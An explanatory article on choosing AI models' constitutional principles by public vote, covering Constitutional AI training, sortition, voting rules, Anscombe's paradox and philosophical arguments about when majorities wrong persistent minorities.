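# Majority Voting on AI Principles and the Minorities Who Disagree

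## What does it mean to choose an AI model's principles democratically?

In AI development, a constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses in training to shape how an AI model behaves. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A principle might be to avoid insults or to present more than one side of a dispute. The developer's own staff have usually written the list, but since 2023 some developers have also asked members of the public what should be on it. Choosing the principles democratically means, at a minimum, that the people asked have an equal say and that their votes decide what goes in.

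The usual argument for asking the public comes from political philosophy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that designers should not try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. No existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality, and even someone who had found the truth could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building a single doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel asked instead whether there is a fair way to choose principles among people who will continue to disagree. Possible answers included voting, looking for principles that people already share, such as human rights, and asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society.

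### How a constitution enters training

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They trained a model in two stages and wrote a separate set of 16 harmlessness principles for each stage.

They first gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They told the model to criticise its own answer against one principle, drawn at random from the first set, and then rewrite the answer. After four rounds for each prompt, they trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

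In the second stage, another model, called the feedback model, used the principles to compare responses. The newly trained model produced two responses to the same prompt. The feedback model received the conversation, the two responses, labelled A and B, and one principle drawn at random from the second set, and had to choose the better response. The probabilities it assigned to A and B were recorded as the judgement on that pair. Under one principle, the better response was the less harmful one, which "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers collected 182,831 of these judgements, added human judgements of helpfulness, and trained a further model to predict a score for any response. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring responses.

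Nobody voted on these principles. Bai and colleagues described their choice as fairly ad hoc and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should redo it. A vote on the list would matter because their procedure uses each listed principle to decide a share of the comparisons and never uses one that narrowly missed the list, however many people wanted it.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses no written list of principles. People compare pairs of responses, and the model learns from their choices. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) relied on about 40 contractors for OpenAI, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to only one contractor, so most disagreements were never recorded, but the training still settles them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*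 (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that, under ideal conditions, the standard training formula ranks responses by the average share of people who prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The raters therefore take part in something close to an election without being told the voting rule. A constitution raises the same problem for principles instead of responses, but outsiders can at least see it.

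In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles, the format it used in 2022, with a long document that explains the company's reasons, because it believes a model needs to understand those reasons to exercise good judgement in new situations. Claude still uses the document to rank possible responses, among other things. The company wrote it, with feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. A vote on separate statements produces a list, so it suits the 2022 format better than the 2026 one.

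### From a public to a model

Choosing an AI model's principles democratically requires at least five decisions: which public counts, who takes part on its behalf, how organisers collect statements, how they turn votes into one result, and how that result enters training. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles from about a thousand US adults. Their paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, described decisions of this kind as "subjective decision points".

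Someone first has to decide who counts as the public. Huang and colleagues chose adults in the United States. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) is about national, open-source models and uses Denmark as its example. Ouyang and colleagues listed the developer, its customers, their users and the wider population as stakeholders, and concluded that no one can align a system to everyone's preferences at once. The organisers cannot settle the question by vote, because they must decide who may vote before holding one. Beltoft and colleagues describe this as a bootstrapping problem, in which whoever designs the procedure makes value-laden choices that no democratic process has authorised.

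The whole public can rarely take part, so organisers pick a sample. Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with quotas so that the panel resembles the population. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers invite thousands of people at random and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. College graduates volunteer more readily than others, so organisers set quotas for education, age, gender and other traits to correct the imbalance. These quotas conflict with giving every volunteer an equal chance, because people from groups that seldom volunteer need a higher chance of selection than the rest. In one case, organisers needed a panel of 110 from 1,727 volunteers. The average chance of selection was 6.4%, but an algorithm then in wide use gave some volunteers a chance of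 0.03% or less. The paper's own algorithm raised the lowest chance to 2.6%, which is as high as the quotas allowed.

Formats differ in what the participants then do. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, bring its members together to discuss the issues in moderated small groups with briefing materials and experts, and survey them again. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* traces the format to James Fishkin in 1988 and counts more than 150 uses. The results are percentages from before and after the discussion, and the participants need not agree on anything. A citizens' assembly is a panel chosen by lottery that learns about an issue, deliberates and votes on joint recommendations. Flanigan and colleagues recount how two such assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and of abortion. Huang and colleagues instead had their participants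 vote online on one another's statements.

People can vote only on the statements they are shown, which gives power to whoever prepares them. Huang and colleagues started the process with 21 statements of their own. They removed duplicates, insults and proposals they judged irrelevant, including one that the AI should report illegal activity, which their model could not do. When there are many thousands of contributions, a language model may sort them. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite people's free-text remarks as principles, used software to group similar principles, and had the model summarise the most central ones in each group. They scored the summaries of general values by how central they were, as a rough proxy for consensus. An unusual concern can be lost at that point, before anyone has voted on it. To group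 these remarks, Bell and colleagues chose a method meant to keep different sets of values represented. Cruder methods may lose more. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which summaries by language models systematically under-represented minority perspectives.

Organisers need an aggregation rule to turn individual votes into a collective choice. The most familiar is majority rule, under which a proposal passes when more than half of those voting support it. Gabriel gave the usual reasons for it: groups may decide better than individuals, every vote counts the same, and more people end up living under rules they endorsed. The last reason can hold even if the same people lose every time. A list of principles also needs a cut-off. Huang and colleagues took the best-supported statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the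 number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so the length of that document determined how much support a public statement needed.

Voters do not control the final step. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements so that no idea would count twice, then reworded them as instructions for comparing responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model then has to determine what is respectful in a given conversation, and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles.

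A developer may also decline to use the result. Drawing on Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", Beltoft and colleagues distinguish consulting people, which commits the organiser to nothing, from giving them binding power. They propose a committee of developers and citizens. In a computer simulation, the constitution stayed almost free of harmful provisions when developers held at least three quarters of the seats, even if every citizen was hostile. That result assumes that developers never act in bad faith, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that such a committee leaves citizens with less real power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major developers have explored democratic input but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

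Fairness at one of these steps does not guarantee fairness at the next. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, an accurate sample will too, and the 60 percent will win a majority vote. A correct vote count does little for people whose concern was already removed by a moderator or left out of a summary. A well-run vote also does nothing for the participants if the developer doesn't use the result.

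### Three meanings of "minority"

Writers on voting and AI use the word "minority" for different sets of people. A dissenting minority is the people who voted against a principle that passed, whatever their demographic group, and its members can change from one vote to the next. A persistent minority is a group that loses on most questions because its opinions often differ from the majority's. A demographic minority shares a trait such as ethnicity, language or disability, but its members may not agree with each other.

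The remedy depends on which meaning of "minority" a writer has in mind. Ouyang and colleagues were thinking of demographic groups when they suggested that raters from a group might deserve more weight on text that especially affects it. Beltoft and colleagues worry about persistent minorities. They regard the process as faulty if the same constituency is in the minority in revision after revision of a constitution, and they want the losing positions recorded because nobody could otherwise detect the fault.

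Sometimes the same people are a minority in all three senses. Suppose a country votes that its public chatbot should answer only in the national language, use only the national place names and follow the national school curriculum in history. If the speakers of a regional language vote against all of these principles and nearly everyone else votes for them, the speakers are a dissenting minority on each question, a persistent minority across the list and a demographic minority.

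The people who dissent from a principle may not belong to the ethnic minority it affects. In 2007, a deliberative poll in Sofia dealt with policy towards the Roma, an ethnic minority in Bulgaria. The share of participants who thought that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, according to Stanford University. If the participants had voted on a principle of integration, that 21% would have been the dissenting minority, and there is no reason to suppose that they were mainly Roma. A rule that protected every dissenting minority would also have protected these supporters of separate neighbourhoods.

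### Caputo's claim

In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Oxford, took the experiment by Huang and colleagues as the leading example of democratic input. He objected that even if organisers select representative participants, the principles follow the majority vote "despite substantial minorities of the voters disagreeing". He added that language models already tend to reproduce the predominant views in their training text, so a majority vote pushes them further towards those views.

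In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) calls choosing a model's principles democratically "a kind of rule by the majority". The chosen principles govern the model in every conversation, including those with people who reject some or all of them. Caputo grants that all democracy has this weakness, but suggests that it may matter more when the majority's morality enters a conversation as private as one between a person and a chatbot.

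The claim has two parts, and both need testing. The first is that a representative sample does not by itself protect people who hold minority views. Arithmetic supports this if participants vote as they would have at home, but discussion might change their votes. The second is that the principles follow the majority. This only loosely describes Caputo's own example, because Huang and colleagues did not rank statements by a plain majority. They used a score that multiplies the levels of agreement in different opinion groups, which are clusters of participants with similar votes, so strong dissent in one group lowers a statement's rank. How many people are still outvoted under this score, and whether a different voting rule would leave fewer outvoted, depends on how participants voted.

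## How can majority voting leave a large minority with none of its principles?

The same people tend to lose one vote after another if the organisers count the votes on each principle separately, without regard to who has already won or lost, and people's opinions are correlated. Correlated here means that a person's vote on one principle predicts their vote on the others, so those who lose the first vote are likely to be outvoted on the rest.

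*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case on Polis, an open-source platform where participants submit short comments and agree or disagree with those of others. Polis lists the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% agree with another, only comments from the first set appear on the list. A reader of the list would not learn that almost half of the participants wanted something else. The designers of Polis recognised the problem and added a second procedure, meant to represent each opinion group.

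### A vote among ten people

Suppose ten people use approval voting to choose five principles for a model from a pool of ten. Each person can approve any number of principles, and the five with the most approvals win. Six people approve only A1 to A5, and the other four approve only B1 to B5. Each A principle gets six approvals and each B principle gets four, so A1 to A5 take all five places, and four of the ten people get none of the principles they approved. Majority rule gives the same result, because only the A principles have the support of more than half the group.

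The minority's size makes no difference as long as it is below half. One dissenter out of ten would get nothing, and so would 49 out of 100. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) made the same point about decisions taken one after another in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. If a fixed 51% always votes together, it decides every question, and the other 49% can at most break ties.

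Approval voting produces this result because it maximises the total number of approvals. A1 to A5 receive 30 approvals, five from each of six people. If B1 and B2 replaced A4 and A5, the total would be 26, because six people would approve three principles each and four would approve two each. Every B principle that replaces an A principle lowers the total by two. An approval adds one to the total whether it gives someone a fifth principle or a first. Proportional voting rules, covered in a later section, weight these cases differently.

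The result also depends on the length of the list and how many statements people propose. If the list had six places, the sixth would go to a B principle, because the larger group would have run out of principles to approve. If the larger group had proposed more statements, it would take the sixth place too, even if several of its statements expressed much the same idea. Organisers can reduce this effect by merging similar statements, as Huang and colleagues did. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a related effect when software selects the principles instead of a public vote. When the software chose the principles that individually best reproduced people's recorded judgements, without checking for similarity, the resulting constitutions contained several very similar principles.

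### How far real votes follow this pattern

Few publics divide as neatly as the ten people do, so Chandak and colleagues simulated voters as points on a two-dimensional map, gathered in clusters. In each of 50 successive decisions, every voter approved the options closest to them. With two thirds of the voters in one cluster and one third in another, approval voting often left the worst-off quarter of voters approving almost none of the decisions. The same happened with one cluster of 40% and three of 20%, so a group can dominate without being a majority if its opponents are divided.

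They also analysed anonymised ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, which show how each voter voted on every office and ballot initiative. In Shasta County, California, the data covered 41 voting districts with an average of 32 questions and 1,682 voters. Choosing the option with the most votes on each question, as these elections do, spread satisfaction less equally than any of the alternatives they tried. One proportional rule made the spread more equal while barely lowering average satisfaction. In practice, the loss can therefore be smaller than the drop from 30 approvals to 26 in the ten-person example, because voters in different camps often agree on something.

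The evidence from Polis is mixed. Halpern and colleagues used approval voting to select five, seven or ten comments from each of 13 discussions on the platform. The selection missed their benchmark for fair representation in 38% of cases, though they remarked that approval voting did surprisingly well in most of the others. The 38% is only a rough guide to how often groups go unrepresented, because a selection can miss the benchmark and still be fair. The researchers also used software to estimate missing votes, since most participants had voted on only a fraction of the comments.

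The researchers found a clearer failure when they combined votes from two Reddit forums at opposite ends of American politics, r/politics and r/Conservative. With 608 voters, approval voting selected ten of 2,135 comments. About 60% of the voters approved at least seven of the ten, while about 25% approved one or none. A rule designed to spread representation reduced the share who approved one or none to less than 10%. Because the researchers deliberately joined two opposed groups, the result applies to a polarised public and does not show how common such publics are.

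Averaging people's preferences instead of counting votes can still leave a minority underrepresented. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a proposal for deciding whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident. The proposal represents each person's preferences as weights on the features of an outcome, then averages the weights. In a simplified model with two groups, each with uniform opinions, the minority won a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grew as the groups disagreed more often. The paper's formula implies that a 40% minority wins about 37% of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only about 26% if they disagree about five sixths of them. If the groups can misreport their preferences, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome,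 meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report.

Training one model on everybody's answers can have a similar effect. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on answers to such accident dilemmas, with an equal number from each of 197 countries. They also trained a separate model for each country and let these models vote. On dilemmas chosen to provoke disagreement, the single model made the same choice as approval voting 84% of the time.

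### Anscombe's paradox

Voting on one issue at a time can also leave most of the voters on the losing side of most issues. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three issues:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues lost |
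|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each issue passes by three votes to two. Voters 4 and 5 always vote together, and a different one of voters 1, 2 and 3 joins them on each issue. As a result, voters 1, 2 and 3, who are a majority, each lose on two of the three issues.

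If the five voters then had to choose between this outcome and its opposite, No on all three issues, the opposite would win by three votes to two. In the same way, a majority could reject a constitution as a whole even if each of its principles had majority support. This assumes that people judge a constitution by how many of its principles they agree with and give each principle the same importance.

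*The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives an example with nine voters and seven topics in which five voters disagree with most of the majority decisions. Reversing just one of those decisions produces a package of decisions that most voters support. But in the worst case, a package with majority support can follow the majority on only slightly more than half of the topics.

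The paradox can occur only when votes are fairly close. Wagner (1983) showed in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* that it cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote across the issues. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the issues, so losing votes must make up more than a quarter of all votes cast. In the example, they make up six out of fifteen, or 40%.

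Wagner's rule does not protect a minority from losing on every principle. If 80% of the public vote one way on every principle and 20% vote the other way, the average majority is 80% and the paradox cannot occur, but the 20% still get nothing they voted for. The ten-person vote is not an example of the paradox either, because six of the ten people get everything they asked for.

### What yes-or-no votes leave out

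A yes-or-no vote does not record how much people care. In the ten-person example, the count would be six to four even if the six only mildly liked A5 and the four found a model trained on it unusable. The same votes in Anscombe's paradox could also reflect different priorities. If voters 1, 2 and 3 each care mainly about the one issue on which they voted Yes, all five voters get what matters most to them. If they care mainly about the other two issues, counting their lost votes understates how bad the outcome is for them.

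Baharav and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which American partisans differed greatly over which issues were important, and they work out how such differences affect issue-by-issue voting. If all voters weight the issues the same way, some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents and follows the majority on issues carrying more than half of the total weight. If voters use even two different sets of weights, this is no longer guaranteed, and every package with at least as many supporters as opponents can be arbitrarily far from the majority's choices on the separate issues.

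Some voting methods let people show how strongly they feel. Under storable voting, a person can save a vote for a later question that matters more to them. Under quadratic voting, people spend a budget of credits to buy more votes on some questions than on others. Both methods make people give up influence on some questions to gain it on others. Asking for ratings is easier, but it rewards exaggeration. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine three people who rate a model's response from 0 to 10. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the first person pulls the average down to 4, closer to what they want. The median, or middle rating, would stay at 6 whatever that person reported. It resists exaggeration, but for the same reason it does not respond to a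 minority's strong objections.

An approval ballot also doesn't record why someone withheld approval. The four people in the example may have no objection to A1 to A5 but want other things, or they may reject all five. Either way, the list leaves out what they wanted, but if they reject all five, they must also live with a model trained on principles they oppose. Which of these losses gives them a fair complaint is a moral question that counting votes can't settle.

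Separate votes also don't reveal which trade-offs people would accept. The six might give up A4 and A5 if the four supported the rest of their list, and the four might settle for B1 and B2, but neither group can express this when they vote on one principle at a time. Bell and colleagues found a similar gap between judgements of single principles and judgements of whole constitutions. Participants showed little preference between the individual principles that two methods had produced, but when they compared whole constitutions, they preferred those from one method on every measure. Factuality mattered most in these comparisons, although people had rated it much like other principles when they judged each one separately. Bell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check a finished constitution with the people it is meant to represent before training a model on it.

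### Principles that conflict

Separate votes can even produce a list that no model could follow. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, called the underlying problem the discursive dilemma: majorities can endorse a set of judgements that contradict one another even when every individual's own judgements are consistent. Suppose that three people vote on what a model should do when users ask about the maximum dose of a medicine:

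| | Tell adults the maximum dose if they ask | Give children and adults the same answers | Do not tell children the maximum dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each voter has a workable policy. Voter 1 wants the model to answer everyone, voter 2 wants it to answer only adults, and voter 3 wants it to answer no one. Every principle passes by two votes to one, but a model cannot obey all three. Dropping any one would make the list consistent, but it would also overrule a majority and amount to choosing one voter's policy over the other two. Dropping the third principle, for example, leaves exactly what voter 1 wanted.

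If nobody repairs the list, the model would be trained on conflicting principles. Bai and colleagues' method applies one principle per comparison, so different comparisons would push the model in different directions, and the vote would not have determined which principle should prevail.

A similar conflict can arise between general principles and the behaviour that follows from them. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators who agree that a model should give a response only if it is both safe and helpful. One thinks a response is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and the third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Two of the three therefore think the response is safe and two think it is helpful, but two also think the model should not give it.

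With more conditions, a group can end up endorsing something that none of its members wants. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each condition has two supporters, but each employee rejects one condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If they voted only on the conditions and were bound by the results, they would have to make the sacrifice anyway. People who vote on general principles and leave a model to apply them run the same risk.

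The difficulty remains when people give numbers instead of yes-or-no votes. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example in which three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers and a country's total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, because the first two multiply to give the third. But the median estimates of the first two multiply to €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. A common remedy, mentioned by Conitzer and colleagues, is to consider only consistent results and choose the one closest to what people reported. This guarantees a list that a model can follow, but the list may still include none of a minority's principles. The remedy would change nothing in the ten-person vote, because none of the principles there conflict.

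### When the problem is mild

Losses do less harm when they fall on different people. Suppose ten people adopt five principles, each by six votes to four, but the four dissenters change from one principle to the next. The twenty losing votes can then be spread so that everyone loses twice and wins three times. In the original example, the same four people cast all twenty losing votes. In a large group, if each person had a 60% chance of supporting each of the five winning principles, independently of their other opinions, only about 1% of people would oppose all five. If the group were instead divided into two fixed camps of 60% and 40%, then 40% would oppose all five.

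The problem is also mild when people mostly agree. If every two people differ on fewer than half of the questions, nobody can lose every vote. Someone who did would disagree with most of the others on each question, and so would differ from some of them on at least half of the questions. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a proof by Laffond and Lainé that a stricter limit also rules out Anscombe's paradox, which cannot occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41% of the questions.

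Real groups often agree on a good deal. Chandak and colleagues had to select accident dilemmas that divided opinion, because dilemmas drawn at random usually produced very similar preferences across countries. Most of the Polis discussions contained several comments that nearly everyone approved. Halpern and colleagues removed every comment with more than 60% approval before running their tests, because such comments made their representation standards trivial to meet.

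Shared principles can also make a result look fairer than it is. If all ten people in the original example also approved an eleventh principle, that the model should be honest, approval voting would select honesty and four of the A principles. The four people in the minority would get one principle they approve, but they would still lose on every question that divided the group.

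## When is it wrong to outvote a minority?

Losing a vote is not an injustice in itself. Any decision disappoints someone unless everyone agrees, and requiring unanimity would let one objector block everyone else. In the ten-person vote described earlier, four people got none of the principles they approved. To show that the other six wronged them, they would have to point to something more than the loss, and what would count depends on why a majority should get its way.

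### The case for majority rule

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets four modest conditions. The procedure must give exactly one result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes. The result must not depend on who cast which vote (anonymity). The procedure must not favour either option in advance (neutrality). And if an option is tied or winning, and one voter moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option must win (positive responsiveness). Hansen (2009), in notes with the same title, writes a vote for the first option as 1, indifference as 0 and a vote for the second as −1. Under majority rule, the first option wins if the 1s outnumber the −1s.

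Other procedures fail at least one condition. Giving experts two votes each breaks anonymity. Requiring two thirds of the votes to adopt a principle, as some citizens' assemblies might, breaks neutrality, because blocking the principle takes fewer votes than adopting it. But May's theorem covers only a single choice between two options. It does not apply to filling five places from ten candidates, and it does not take into account who lost on earlier questions. The same people can lose every vote in a series even if each vote meets all four conditions.

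The French mathematician Condorcet offered a different argument in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose a question has a right answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and voters make their mistakes independently. A majority of an odd number of voters is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ = 0.216 for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 for exactly two), and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

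If the theorem applied to AI principles, people who lost a vote would have a reason to change their minds as well as to accept the result. The strength of that reason would depend on the margin. Suppose both answers seemed equally likely before the vote and each voter is right 60% of the time. After a vote of 51 to 50, the majority's answer has only a 60% chance of being right, because 50 votes on each side cancel out, leaving the evidence of one voter. The odds in its favour rise to more than 2,000 to one if the vote is 60 to 41.

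The assumptions are hard to meet. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, explain why nobody can rule out voters being this unreliable on disputed moral questions. Researchers can test whether a facial recognition system identifies blurred photographs of Barack Obama because they know which photographs show him, but they have no such check on whether a self-driving car should endanger the old to protect the young. If most people in a society undervalue the old, collecting more of their votes will not correct the error.

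Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that a panel of moral experts could appeal to the same theorem. They also see a tension in using it to defend public votes on AI principles, because the theorem assumes that moral questions have right answers, while supporters of such votes often start from doubt about whether such answers exist.

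The argument from equal respect avoids this difficulty because it does not claim that the majority is right. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that when people disagree in good faith but still need a common decision, majority rule gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have while counting everyone's equally. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano added that people need to be able to see that they are being treated as equals. When they disagree about what equal treatment requires, an equal say is a form of it that they can all recognise. Someone who defied the result would be putting their own judgement above everyone else's. The losers therefore have a reason to accept a decision they believe is mistaken, provided they really had an equal say.

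### Tyranny of the majority

A majority can want things that seriously harm other people, and counting votes doesn't prevent that harm. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), James Madison observed that voting defeats a minority faction but gives power to a majority one. In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville asked where a wronged person could turn when the majority formed public opinion, elected the legislature and filled the juries. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), feared social pressure as much as law, because prevailing opinion reaches further into people's private lives. Caputo has a similar concern about a majority's morality entering private conversations with a chatbot.

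The objection also requires that the people who lose the vote are the people it harms. Waldron argued in a 2006 essay on judicial review that this is often false. A vote on a group's rights may not divide the group from everyone else, since its members may disagree among themselves and outsiders may take its side. For example, the supporters of separate neighbourhoods in the Sofia poll could have lost a vote on integration without losing any right. Waldron did not deny that majorities can be tyrannical, but argued that a defeat is not evidence of tyranny until someone shows how it harmed the losers.

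Supporters of majority rule can also reply that any alternative gives the deciding power to a smaller group, which may treat others no better. If a minority can block change, the people who suffer under the existing arrangement get no relief.

A DeepMind team raised the objection against its own work. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an investment game. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received between two and ten each. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before being shared out. The researchers trained an AI system to share out the fund in whatever way would win the most votes from the players. Its scheme won 66% of the vote against equal shares and 54.5% against the strongest standard alternative.

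The researchers warned that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority", favouring the many at the expense of the few. They thought this was less of a danger in their game because the poorer players outnumbered the richer one. That reason doesn't apply where the majority is already better off. They said developers could add constraints to the system's goal to protect particular groups, but took no position on whether developers should.

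One of their comparisons shows that a majority can have a reason to treat a minority well when it needs the minority's money. They trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When the players started with unequal amounts, this system paid out mainly to the three poorer players and neglected the richest. In games with real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57% of participants preferred the original scheme. People who lose a vote on a model's principles seldom have anything comparable to withhold.

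### Persistent minorities

A group that always loses may have a complaint even if the majority treats it decently. Christiano argues that an equal say matters because people have an interest in living in a society that makes sense to them and that they have helped to shape. Members of a persistent minority have the same vote as everyone else but shape almost nothing, so they live in a society arranged according to other people's ideas. Christiano concludes that the majority's decisions have less authority over such a group, although they may be fair in other respects.

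In *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), the legal scholar Lani Guinier argued that losers have good reason to accept majority rule when majorities shift, because they may win next time. That reason disappears when the same bloc wins every time. Guinier illustrated the alternative of taking turns with a children's magazine puzzle in which four children want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. Asked which game the children would play, her young son said both, first tag and then hide-and-seek.

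However, an equal say does not guarantee equal success. A group may keep losing because its proposals are bad or because it has failed to persuade anyone. If a tenth of participants want a model to insult immigrants, they are not entitled to a share of the principles. Even when votes on different principles are unrelated, a few people will also lose often by chance, without sharing an outlook that the others have shut out.

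A persistent minority's complaint is most convincing when its proposals are reasonable and the majority could have shared the decision without giving up much. A country cannot drive on both sides of the road, so the losers of that vote can hardly ask for a turn. But a constitution with room for five principles can include three from one group and two from another, unless they conflict. The complaint is therefore stronger against a vote on a list of principles than against many of the single decisions that governments make.

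### Rights that no vote may override

Some claims seem too important for any number of votes to outweigh. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel described rights as claims that individuals hold against a collective and that resist being added up with other people's interests. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that a discriminatory policy would not be just even if a population strongly supported it. Neuman adds that a model might be accused of failing to represent human values because it rejected a common prejudice.

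This argument rejects May's neutrality condition for some questions. A proposal that a model should help users persecute a religious group does not deserve the same treatment in advance as a proposal that it should refuse. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises a conception of democracy that looks for the majority's true values and then pushes ideological minorities to conform. As an example of a limit on majorities, Masley says that Christians may not force non-Christians to attend church, however many Christians there are.

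Waldron replies that people also disagree about rights. One person thinks that free speech protects a racist joke, and another thinks that the people it targets have a right not to hear it from a public service. Someone has to decide, and judges who disagree also settle the matter by majority vote, with far fewer voters. This reply is weaker for rights that voting depends on, such as free speech and the equal vote. Christiano argued that when a majority takes these away, it undermines the equality that gave its decisions authority.

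Even when people agree on a right, it may be hard to build into a model. Gabriel pointed out that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which suits goals that allow trade-offs. A right is supposed to hold however large the reward for violating it, and existing methods of training under constraints tended to satisfy those constraints only approximately. A list of rights can limit what a vote puts into a constitution, but it is only a partial safeguard unless the model reliably obeys it.

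### Protections that a state has and a model may lack

In democratic states, regular elections give outvoted people another chance to win, so they do not have to rely on the majority's goodwill. When a developer polls the public, it decides whether to hold another poll, and the people who lose have no scheduled chance to reverse the result. A developer can revise a model's principles more easily than a country can amend its constitution, but this helps the outvoted only if they have some influence over the revision.

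Changing coalitions also protect minorities. In a parliament, a small party can support a larger one's budget in return for a law it cares about. Madison thought a large republic would contain so many interests that few majorities would hold together for long. A vote on AI principles may draw on an equally varied public, but participants who vote separately on short statements cannot trade support in this way.

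Someone who believes a law violates their constitutional rights can often challenge it in a court that did not write it. A model's constitution usually has no such independent review. The developer must still obey ordinary laws, such as those against discrimination, but a person who objects to a lawful principle can appeal only to the company that adopted it.

Federalism lets people who are a minority nationally be a majority in their own province. The national models that Beltoft and colleagues propose would do something similar between countries, since Danes would not have to live with principles chosen by Americans. Inside Denmark, everyone would still share one list of principles. Dividing decisions by territory also does little for people whose opinions are unusual everywhere.

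The most common reply is that nobody has to use a particular model. Steingrüber and Baum consider this reply through the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its principles. If the user can easily buy meat without it or use another assistant, the refusal is no more coercive than a local supermarket that sells only vegan products. But if shopping without that assistant has become impractical, the people who chose its principles are restricting what the user can do. On this view, a company with many competitors may adopt principles that would be objectionable if it had a monopoly.

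Switching to another model helps an outvoted minority only if that model follows different principles. If every developer polled the same national public and adopted whatever the majority wanted, a public divided 60 to 40 would give every model the principles of the same 60%. Competition might correct this, because 40% of the public is a large market and some company would probably want to serve it. Companies would have less reason to serve a group of 2%. Schools and employers may also choose a model for people who cannot refuse to use it.

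Some of the people a model affects are not its users. Schuster and Kilov give the example of self-driving cars that protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Only the passengers can switch to a different car, so pedestrians have no control over which cars they meet. Job applicants are no better able to avoid the system an employer chooses to screen applications.

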